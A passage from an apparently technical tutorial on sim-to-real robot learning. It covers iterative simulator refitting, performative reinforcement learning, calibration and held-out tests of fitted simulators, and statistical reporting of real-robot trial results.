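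This guarantee holds even if no model is correct. Either the method finds a good policy, or no available model fits the combined data well. In the second case, the fitting error stays high, so the engineer can detect the problem and add the missing physics. A batch method gives no such warning, because a model can fit its batch closely and still produce a bad policy.

Following the theory exactly takes a lot of robot time. To match the discounted return, the method stops each run of the policy at random and keeps only the last transition. With γ = 0.99, it keeps one transition per 100 steps on average. Keeping whole rollouts makes better use of the robot's time, but successive transitions are then dependent, which the sampling analysis doesn't cover.

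### Refitting the block's friction

On the floor with drag, refitting the friction-only simulator to the policy's own push brought the block close to its 0.50 m target. Suppose the engineer starts again from the fit to pushes at 1 m/s, but the target is now 0.77 m. After each attempt, the engineer refits friction to the latest slide alone and trains again:

| Round | Friction in training | Push | Real stopping point |
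|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 2.65 N·s | 0.63 m |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.94 N·s | 0.75 m |
| 3 | 0.59 | 2.99 N·s | 0.77 m |

Two runs of the policy nearly remove the 14 cm error that the slow pushes left. The friction estimate settles at 0.594, which doesn't suit other targets. If the target moves to 0.11 m, a policy trained at 0.594 sends the block 0.14 m. The original estimate of 0.47 would have been almost exactly right for that target.

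Now suppose the engineer follows Ross and Bagnell and uses the slow pushes as exploration data, so that half of the collected data comes from slow pushes and half from the policy's own. The effect on the task depends on which discrepancy the fit minimizes. If it minimizes squared errors in distance, the fast slides dominate the fit and the block eventually stops at 0.767 m, only 3 mm short. If it minimizes squared errors as a fraction of each distance, the slow pushes count about as much as the fast ones, and the block stops at 0.70 m.

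Exploration data from the wrong conditions can therefore reduce accuracy when the simulator is misspecified. The slow pushes don't satisfy the guarantee either, because they contain no speeds above 1 m/s, which makes the mismatch factor for the ideal push infinite. A person pushing the block by hand until it stops near the target would provide better exploration data. Ross and Bagnell likewise recommend exploring where good policies go, which may differ from where an experiment designed for parameter estimation would go.

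The combined data do show that the simulator is missing something. With friction set to 0.594, it predicts that the slow pushes will stop more than 2 cm short of where they really do. With enough slides to average out the measurement error, the engineer can see that no single friction value fits both speeds.

### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The learner fitted linear models, while a more complicated simulator stood in for the real helicopter. One task was to hover in strong random disturbances. The other, called a nose-in funnel, was to circle a vertical axis four times with the nose pointing toward it.

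In one version of the hovering task, the controls took effect one step late. A linear model of the current state cannot represent this delay, so the true system was outside the model class. The learner collected 100 transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. For the funnel, it collected 500 transitions per round for 100 rounds.

The exploration data came from three sources: small random variations around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added to its commands. Over 20 repetitions, the iterative method did better than the batch method with every source. It always performed well given enough rounds. In each version of the hovering task, the batch method did well with only one of the three sources, and an engineer would not know beforehand which one to choose.

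In the hovering task, the iterative method even outperformed the expert, a controller computed from a linear approximation of the true dynamics. The disturbances and the delay pushed the expert into states where that approximation was poor. The iterative method also used a linear model, but its model was more useful because it was fitted to the states its own policies visited.

An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng (2005) also keeps all its data, but it uses the expert only in the first round. It improved at first and then stopped improving, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of new expert data. In a 50-round experiment with the same amount of data in each round, the expert's share of the data falls to 2% and may have little effect on the fit.

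These results support collecting data repeatedly from two sources, though the test was entirely in simulation. Ross and Bagnell also built the expert from the true model, which an engineer with a real helicopter would not have.

### What a loop loses by using only the latest rollouts

SimOpt collects data from each new policy, which addresses the main weakness of a batch. But each update compares simulations only with the latest real rollouts, and the loop has no continuing source of exploration data. SimOpt keeps information from earlier rounds only in the Gaussian from which the next update starts.

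A loop of this kind can repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a wet floor has friction 0.5 after pushes of up to 2.5 m/s, but after any faster push a film of water lowers the friction to 0.3 for the whole slide. The target is still 0.77 m. A policy trained at 0.5 pushes the block at 2.75 m/s, and it slides 1.28 m. Refitting to that slide gives 0.3, so the next push is 2.13 m/s and the block stops at 0.46 m. Refitting now gives 0.5 again, and the loop alternates between these two pushes indefinitely.

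Fitting all the slides so far breaks the cycle. If the fit minimizes squared error in distance, the third push is 2.25 m/s, and later ones climb to about 2.5 m/s and stay near it. Pushes just below that speed stop the block at 0.64 m, as close to the target as this floor allows, but pushes just above it send the block 1.06 m. The last policy may therefore be bad, which is why the guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence.

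A tight KL limit would also reduce the swings, since the simulated friction could change only a little after each slide. In SimOpt's robot experiments, however, the limit was loose over a whole round. The results still improved steadily, so cycling is a possibility that Chebotar and colleagues did not observe.

Adding old rollouts to a SimOpt update would need no extra time on the robot. The engineer would have to store each old policy along with its recordings, because SimOpt compares the recordings with simulated rollouts of the same policy. With five stored policies, each update would need about five times as many simulations. Exploration data would take some robot time, but a short set of demonstrations repeated in each round might be enough. The helicopter results suggest that this could help, although that comparison did not include SimOpt.

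### When deployment changes the real system

Keeping old data makes sense while the real system stays the same, but if deployment changes the system, that data may come from conditions that no longer exist.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a customer likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the idea to policies. Its examples are recommender systems that change their users' behaviour and self-driving cars that change how pedestrians and other drivers act.

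Let R(π, π′) be the return of policy π in the environment that results from deploying π′. Two kinds of policy are important here:

- A performatively stable policy π_S is optimal for the environment that its own deployment brings about, so R(π_S, π_S) ≥ R(π, π_S) for every π.
- A performatively optimal policy π_O has the highest return once the environment has responded, so R(π_O, π_O) ≥ R(π, π) for every π.

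Suppose a robot operates a machine with effort x, and ξ is the machine's output per unit of effort. Harder use causes more wear, so ξ = 1 − 0.5x. The payoff is ξx − x²/2, where the second term is a penalty for energy use. After each deployment, an engineer measures ξ exactly, puts it into the simulator and trains again. With ξ fixed, the best effort is x = ξ. Starting from x = 1, the effort goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, settling at about 0.67.

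At that point the simulator is exactly right about the current machine and the policy is optimal in it, but the payoff is lower than it could be:

| Effort x | Real ξ after deployment | Payoff predicted with ξ = 0.67 | Real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The best effort level is 0.5, because gentler use leaves the machine in better condition. But the simulator predicts that reducing effort to 0.5 would lower the payoff, because it keeps ξ fixed at 0.67. Measuring ξ more precisely cannot correct this error, because the simulator does not model how ξ depends on the policy.

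Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If a policy chooses a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable and gives a reward of ½ per step. Choosing a with probability ¼ raises the average to ½ + ε/8, even though a never gives more reward than b, because using a increases the reward for b.

### When repeated retraining settles down

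Retraining doesn't always reach a stable policy, even when one exists. If wear is more severe, with ξ = 1 − 1.2x, an effort of 0.45 is stable. But retraining from 0.5 gives efforts of 0.40, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.55, and the distance from 0.45 grows by 20% each round.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < κ/β.

Here ε limits how much the data distribution shifts when the model's parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity κ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and the smoothness β limits how fast the loss gradient changes. When the loss curves sharply, a small shift in the data moves the best model only a little. In the machine example κ = β = 1, so a response of 0.5 meets the condition and a response of 1.2 doesn't. With 0.5, the distance to the stable effort halves in each round, which matches the theorem.

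The condition cannot be dropped in general. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is linear, retraining can alternate between two extremes forever, even when the data respond only slightly. If the response is abrupt, a stable point may not exist. In their example, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower, so every prediction is wrong once it is deployed.

They also show that every stable point lies within 2Lε/κ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For efforts between 0 and 1 in the mild-wear example, this bound is 1, while the actual distance is 0.17. The result is therefore mainly useful for showing that stable and optimal points get closer as the response weakens.

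Smaller policy changes can help. With the stronger wear, moving halfway to the new best effort in each round gives efforts of 0.45 and then 0.455, which is almost exactly the stable value. Perdomo and colleagues also prove convergence for gradient steps, but at this step size their theorem requires a response below about 0.29. Half steps work here with a response of 1.2 because more effort lowers ξ, which in turn lowers the best effort. If a response of the same strength instead reinforced each change, smaller steps would slow the divergence but not prevent it.

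In reinforcement learning, the policy also determines which states are reachable and how often they occur. Mandal and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its occupancy d(s, a), the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities change by at most ε_r and ε_p times the change in occupancy. They also subtract (λ/2)‖d‖² from the return. This penalty discourages policies from concentrating on a few states and actions, and it supplies the curvature that the ordinary return lacks. Retraining then converges if

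λ > 12 S^{3/2} (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states.

The required penalty is very large even for a small problem. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ must exceed about two million. If there are four actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty is at least 2.5 million, while the return is at most 10. The theorem then guarantees convergence to a policy that is almost independent of the task.

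In practice, much smaller penalties can suffice. Mandal and colleagues tested a grid world in which one agent proposes moves and others can override them by giving up some reward. The learner controls the first agent, so the others are part of its environment. With a penalty of λ = 1, retraining converged when the others' responses changed smoothly with the learner's policy, but failed to converge when they changed very abruptly. With a smooth response, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and larger values sped up convergence.

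The learner may also have to estimate the changed environment from samples. Those samples come only from the policy it has deployed, so it faces the data problem studied by Ross and Bagnell again. Mandal and colleagues assume that the deployed policy visits often enough everything the new best policy needs. With more sampled trajectories, the policies in their grid world settled closer to the stable one.

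### Gradual changes

Wear and changes in people's habits usually build up over time. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let each new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed policy. They compare three schedules:

- Retrain after every deployment.
- Deploy the same policy k times, then retrain on data from the last deployment only.
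- Deploy it k times, then retrain on data from all k deployments, with more samples from the recent ones.

They prove convergence to a stable policy for all three under conditions like those of Mandal and colleagues. If the environment responds only weakly to the policy, the two schedules that wait need a smaller penalty λ. Mixing the data reduces the number of samples needed from each deployment. For k = 3, with 10% more samples from each successive deployment, the last deployment has to supply only 37% of the total. The theorem covers such an even mix only if the environment changes slowly enough for the older samples to remain informative.

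In a version of the grid world, the mixed schedule converged fastest over 20 trials, whether the other agent adapted quickly or slowly. Part of its advantage came from using more samples for each retraining. Rank and colleagues measured convergence by how soon each run approached its own final behaviour, which doesn't show how good that behaviour was.

Waiting can be the wrong choice when the eventual response is strong. Suppose the machine's ξ moves only a tenth of the way toward 1 − 1.2x after each deployment. Retraining after every deployment then converges to the stable effort of 0.45, because each change in ξ is small. If the engineer instead waits until the wear has fully settled, retraining diverges as before. Waiting is also slow, since ξ takes 29 deployments to complete 95% of the change.

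### Finding the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods for this problem aim only for stable policies. They describe their own as the first to reach an optimal policy with a number of policy evaluations that grows only polynomially as the required error shrinks. Each iteration works as follows:

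1. Choose many random directions in which to change the policy's action probabilities.
2. For each direction, evaluate one policy changed slightly that way and one changed slightly the opposite way. Evaluate each in the environment that it brings about.
3. Use the differences in return to estimate which changes raise the return.
4. Move the policy a small step toward the actions with the highest estimated gain, while keeping every action's probability above a minimum.

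Step 2 separates this method from retraining. At the machine's stable effort of 0.67, an engineer would try efforts of 0.62 and 0.72. After the machine responds, these yield 0.236 and 0.202, respectively, so lower effort is better. The simulator with ξ fixed shows no benefit from a small change in either direction.

Like the convergence results for retraining, the guarantee requires a penalty strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. Chen and Huang provide this penalty by rewarding randomness in the policy's actions. They also assume that the environment responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough. Under these conditions, a policy that no small change can improve maximizes the return with this reward included, though it may not maximize the original return.

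The paper's only experiment uses a synthetic environment with five states and four actions, where an action's reward equals the probability of choosing it. Retraining and the new method both started from a policy that chooses all actions equally often. That policy is already stable, so retraining never changed it, while the new method improved on it considerably. This confirms that retraining can get stuck at a poor stable policy, but the choice of starting policy guaranteed that it would.

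The experiment also used far more policy evaluations than would be practical on a robot. It ran about 802,000, with two evaluations for each of 1,000 directions in each of 401 iterations. Chen and Huang computed each one exactly from the known environment. On a real machine, each would require a deployment long enough for the machine to respond.

### Combining these methods with a learned parameter distribution

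None of these five works tests its method with a learned distribution over simulator parameters. Ross and Bagnell fitted linear models, and the reinforcement-learning experiments on changing environments used grid worlds or synthetic problems. The results of all five works are therefore indirect evidence for the robot methods covered earlier.

A learned distribution could easily hide the environment's response. In the mild-wear example, effort determines ξ exactly. The first three efforts are 1, 0.5 and 0.75, and the measured values of ξ are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625. A maximum-likelihood fit that ignores effort would treat these values as random variation, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Training on the fitted distribution gives an effort of 0.625 and a real payoff of 0.234, still below the optimum.

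If the engineer records the policy with each measurement, two of these deployments are enough to recover the line ξ = 1 − 0.5x, and a simulator that includes this line gives the optimal effort of 0.5. Real data would be noisy and the relationship might not be linear, so the engineer would need more deployments and some idea of which features of the policy cause the wear.

Choosing the distribution by real return, as in BayRn, is another way to account for the response. A simulator with ξ = 0.5 trains a policy with an effort of 0.5, which brings the real ξ to 0.75 and earns the full 0.25. The search could find this setting without a model of wear, as long as each trial lasted long enough for ξ to settle. If the wear were permanent, each trial would leave the machine in a different condition for the next, so the returns from earlier trials would no longer be comparable.

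## Testing the learned distribution and the policy

A wrong parameter distribution can fit its data closely, and a policy with a high simulated return can fail on the real system. Some tests for these problems need no robot time, so an engineer can run those first, before the tests that do.

### Recovering known parameters

The cheapest test runs the whole fitting procedure on a simulator whose parameters the engineer already knows:

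1. Draw a setting of ξ from the starting distribution and hide it from the fitting method.
2. Simulate as many rollouts as the real budget allows, with realistic sensor noise and the policy that will collect the real data.
3. Fit the distribution and record a 90% interval for each parameter.
4. Repeat with new settings, and count how often the intervals contain the hidden values.

A Bayesian method is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. In 100 repeats, a calibrated method's intervals will usually contain the true value between 84 and 96 times. Ten repeats are too few, because intervals that contain the true value only 70% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of containing it at least 9 times.

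The test detects methods that count the same data more than once. If an update counts the same slides of the block four times, the posterior is half as wide as it should be, and its 90% intervals contain the true friction only about 59% of the time. However, a method that returns the starting distribution unchanged is calibrated, so the intervals should also be clearly narrower than the starting range.

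A maximum-likelihood method such as DROPO needs a different version of the test, because the spread of its fitted distribution represents variation and not uncertainty. The hidden system's parameters should vary as the engineer expects the real system's to, and the fitted spread should match the true spread of those parameters.

These tests are easy in one respect, because some parameter setting can always reproduce the hidden system. Generating the hidden data in a different physics engine makes them more realistic. In their review, Muratore and colleagues mention notable differences between two engines, Vortex and Bullet, when policies trained in one ran in the other.

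Fitted parameters may not transfer between physics engines either. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted contact settings for a sponge in the MuJoCo engine and copied them to another engine, PhysX. The sponge's position error in PhysX rose from 25 mm to 525 mm, and the simulated robot failed to lift it. The settings were evidently specific to MuJoCo's contact model.

### Predicting held-out rollouts

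Next, the fitted simulator should predict real rollouts not used in the fit. Holding out whole rollouts is best, because neighbouring moments of one rollout are too similar for a fair test. Some held-out rollouts should use a different policy or speed from those in the fit.

On the floor with drag, the simulator would predict another slow push well using the friction of 0.467 ± 0.009 fitted to pushes at 1 m/s. For a push at 3 m/s, it predicts a distance between 0.94 and 1.03 m with 90% probability, including measurement error, but the real block stops at 0.77 m.

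Yang and colleagues found a similar dependence on speed when they modelled a torque sensor on a robot arm. Adding a lag to the model reduced the error by 13% for a motion at 0.7 Hz but increased it by 32% at 1.3 Hz. They also tested their fitted model of the robot's two arms on a held-out 33-second recording of a person controlling the robot remotely. Joint angle errors ranged from 0.35° to 2.0°, and torque errors from 0.7 to 4.0 N·m. This test covers only one recording and does not show how much of the accuracy came from fitting the arms' mechanical parameters.

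A simulator's overall error can fall while its error in one direction rises. When Yang and colleagues refitted the sponge's friction in PhysX, its overall position error fell from 42 to 27 mm, but its vertical error rose from 13 to 19 mm. For a pen, fitting reduced the error by 0.4 pixels, although the positions marked in the images were uncertain by about 3 pixels. An engineer should therefore check the error in each direction, compare the errors with the measurement noise, and run the original simulator on the same rollouts.

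The prediction error can also be used to roughly predict how well a policy will transfer. The review by Muratore and colleagues describes a method from Zhang and colleagues (2020) that trains a probabilistic model of the motion alongside the policy, in the same randomized simulator, then measures how probable recorded real trajectories are under that model. The method assumes that good prediction goes with good policy performance, but the stiff robot controllers tested by Bronars and colleagues were an exception.

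### Comparing returns across policies

An engineer who uses simulation to choose between policies needs it to rank them correctly. Testing this requires running several policies in both simulation and reality. Here are three pushes on the floor with drag, with the simulated friction fitted to the slow pushes:

| Push | Simulated return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 2.14 N·s | 0 | −0.0046 |
| 2.28 N·s | −0.005 | −0.0003 |
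| 2.41 N·s | −0.018 | −0.0011 |

Simulation ranks the worst of the three pushes first.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) introduced the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient for this purpose. It is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance, which is about −0.6 for the three pushes. An engineer can tune the simulator to raise this coefficient, but then needs to check the improvement on new policies.

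Pearson correlation does not directly measure ranking, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that it can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also accounts for the difference in real success rate between misranked policies. For each policy, it takes the largest such difference from any policy that simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these values over all policies. An MMRV of 0 means that simulation ranked every pair of policies with different real success rates in the correct order.

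A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its success rates are far from the real ones. In *SimFoundry* (2026), three policies for stacking dishes had real success rates of 100%, 100% and 40%, and simulated rates of 34%, 64% and 0%. The MMRV was 0. The simulated results were enough to identify the weakest policy, but not to judge whether any of the policies was good enough to use.

*DREAM* (2026) also reports an MMRV of 0 for three policies on each of two tasks, although simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Three policies are a weak test, because a random order is correct one time in six. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real picking trials. The correlations for opening and closing tasks were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

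Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores over 22 combinations of robot and task, with an average difference of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each combination had its own policy, so the correlation shows that tasks with high real scores also had high simulated scores. Simulation could still misrank two policies for the same task.

Their results also provide little evidence about the value of fitting parameters. On the 14 combinations scored both before and after fitting, the correlation rose from 0.95 to 0.97 and the average difference fell from 0.055 to 0.044. Most scores came from 30 to 100 trials, and Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the scores were plain success rates near 75%, chance alone would make two sets of 50 trials differ by about 0.07 on average.

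These policies also learned from real recordings, as did those in *DREAM*. A policy trained in simulation can exploit the simulator's errors, so its simulated score may be less reliable. In *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), policies trained only on simulated data averaged 0.83 on real robots over eight tasks, compared with 0.75 for policies trained on real data, although the simulation-trained policies sometimes had up to three times as many training episodes. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but an average over tasks does not show whether simulation can rank competing policies.

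Simulated tests seem to predict real results much better when they match the real test conditions. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between real results and scores on an existing set of simulated tasks. When the simulated tasks copied the real setup, the correlation was 0.895.

### When to stop training

Training return is a poor guide to when to stop training, because a policy can adapt to the specific simulators used in training. Suppose friction is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. If training uses one randomly drawn value, the policy learns the perfect push for that value and gets a simulated return of 0. The best average return any push can get over all four values is −0.0163, so the training return is 0.0163 too high. With two random draws, the training return is too high by 0.0089 on average.

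Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overstatement the simulation optimization bias. They prove that it is never negative and that it does not grow, on average, as training uses more simulators. Their method, SPOTA, which they first published in 2018, uses a related quantity to decide when to stop:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
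2. Draw several new sets, and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the reference policy's simulators, with the same starting states and noise. Record how much better the reference policy does.
4. If the candidate does better in some simulator, look for another reference policy that beats it there. If none does, count the difference as zero.
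5. Resample the recorded differences many times to calculate an upper confidence bound on their average.
6. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

The bound limits the optimality gap, which is the average return the candidate loses compared with the best policy for the whole parameter distribution. It does not limit the difference between simulated and real return, and it assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution. If p_φ puts all its weight on a friction of 0.3, the gap is zero, even though the policy stops the block well short of its target on a real floor with friction 0.5. SPOTA can therefore show that training has used enough simulators, but not that they are realistic.

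SPOTA's policies mostly transferred to two real balancing machines, while policies trained at one parameter setting failed in all but two trials. EPOpt's policies also mostly transferred, so the experiment supports randomization more clearly than it supports the stopping rule. SPOTA also needs a lot of computation, since every round trains several reference policies that are not deployed.

### Choosing among trained policies

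Once the training return levels off, it still fluctuates, and engineers often choose among the saved policies by trial and error. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, propose ranking them by a worst-case estimate. Let q(s) be how often a policy visits state s in simulation, and r(s) the reward there. The estimate is

min over ρ of Σ_s ρ(s) r(s), subject to Σ_s ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k,

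where ρ is another distribution over the same states. The constraint also keeps the KL divergence of ρ from q at or below k. A policy scores well if its average reward stays high even when it spends more time in its worst states.

Khor and Weng tested 13 saved policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid that stepped in place. The rank correlation with real reward was negative for training reward, below 0.25 for ordinary simulated reward, and 0.55 for the worst-case estimate at the best value of k. In a harder test on uneven, slippery ground, they ranked five policies by stability. The correlation was −0.3 for simulated reward and 0.3 for worst-case estimates, which reached up to 0.9 with simulated disturbances.

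These results suggest that training reward is a bad way to choose a policy, but they are weaker evidence for using the worst-case ranking instead. A random order of five policies has a rank correlation of at least 0.3 about a third of the time. Khor and Weng also give no rule for setting k, and they needed the real results to find the best value. They state a theorem that the worst-case ranking is at least as reliable for every k, but the proof compares upper limits on two errors, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error.

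### Testing on the real system

The final test runs the chosen policy on the real system, in new trials that played no part in fitting or selection. SimOpt's trials with the peg and the drawer can illustrate how to report the result. For a success rate p̂ in n trials, the Wilson interval is

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table compares it with the simpler interval p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n):

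| Task | Successes | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| Drawer | 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The simple interval includes impossible success rates for the peg and has zero width for the drawer. The drawer policy succeeded in all 20 trials, but it could still plausibly fail one time in seven. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends Wilson or exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

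These intervals assume independent trials. As the survey notes, trials can resemble one another when they share a setup or operator or run continuously, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The intervals also apply to only one trained policy. To evaluate a training method, an engineer has to train several policies and report how much their results differ.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than most robot experiments include. In the puck-sliding experiment, ASID succeeded in seven of ten trials and domain randomization in three. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the Wilson intervals for these counts as 40% to 89% and 11% to 60%. If the two policies were equally good, a difference in successes at least this large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

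*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the number of trials with every percentage. In its example, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. With a uniform prior on each success rate, the probability that the second policy is better is 0.11.

Stopping as soon as the results look significant makes false findings more common. Running an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches will make two equally good policies appear different about 14% of the time. Sequential tests correct for this repeated testing. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) limited each policy to 200 trials. One comparison ended after 150 trials, and another was still inconclusive at 200.

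*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to partial credit and continuous rewards. It reports that these tests needed up to 70% less testing than standard fixed-size methods, and that detailed measures of progress distinguished policies sooner than success or failure alone. Likewise, recording the block's stopping distance would reveal more than recording only whether it stopped close enough to the target.

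### Diagnosing a failure

A failed test usually has several possible causes. Suppose the engineer limits friction to between 0.3 and 0.5 and fits it to pushes at 3 m/s on the floor with drag. The estimate ends at 0.5. Widening the range raises it to the 0.59 found earlier, which is still wrong for slow pushes, because the underlying problem is the missing drag. The table lists checks that can separate the likely causes of common problems:

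| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fit, poor held-out prediction | Missing physics, repeated use of the same data, or a search that shrinks its own spread | Repeat the calibration test. If it passes, plot the real prediction errors against speed, force and time. |
| Estimates drift as the policy changes | A misspecified simulator, or a real system that has changed | Rerun an old policy. If its rollouts match the earlier ones, suspect the simulator. |
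| Parameters pinned at their bounds | A range that is too narrow, or a parameter that compensates for a missing effect | Widen the range within physical limits, refit, and test at another speed. |
| Good fit, failing policy | Recordings that miss the task's conditions, a discrepancy that ignores important errors, or poor policy training | Check the policy's simulated return. If it is high, find where its real and simulated rollouts first diverge. |
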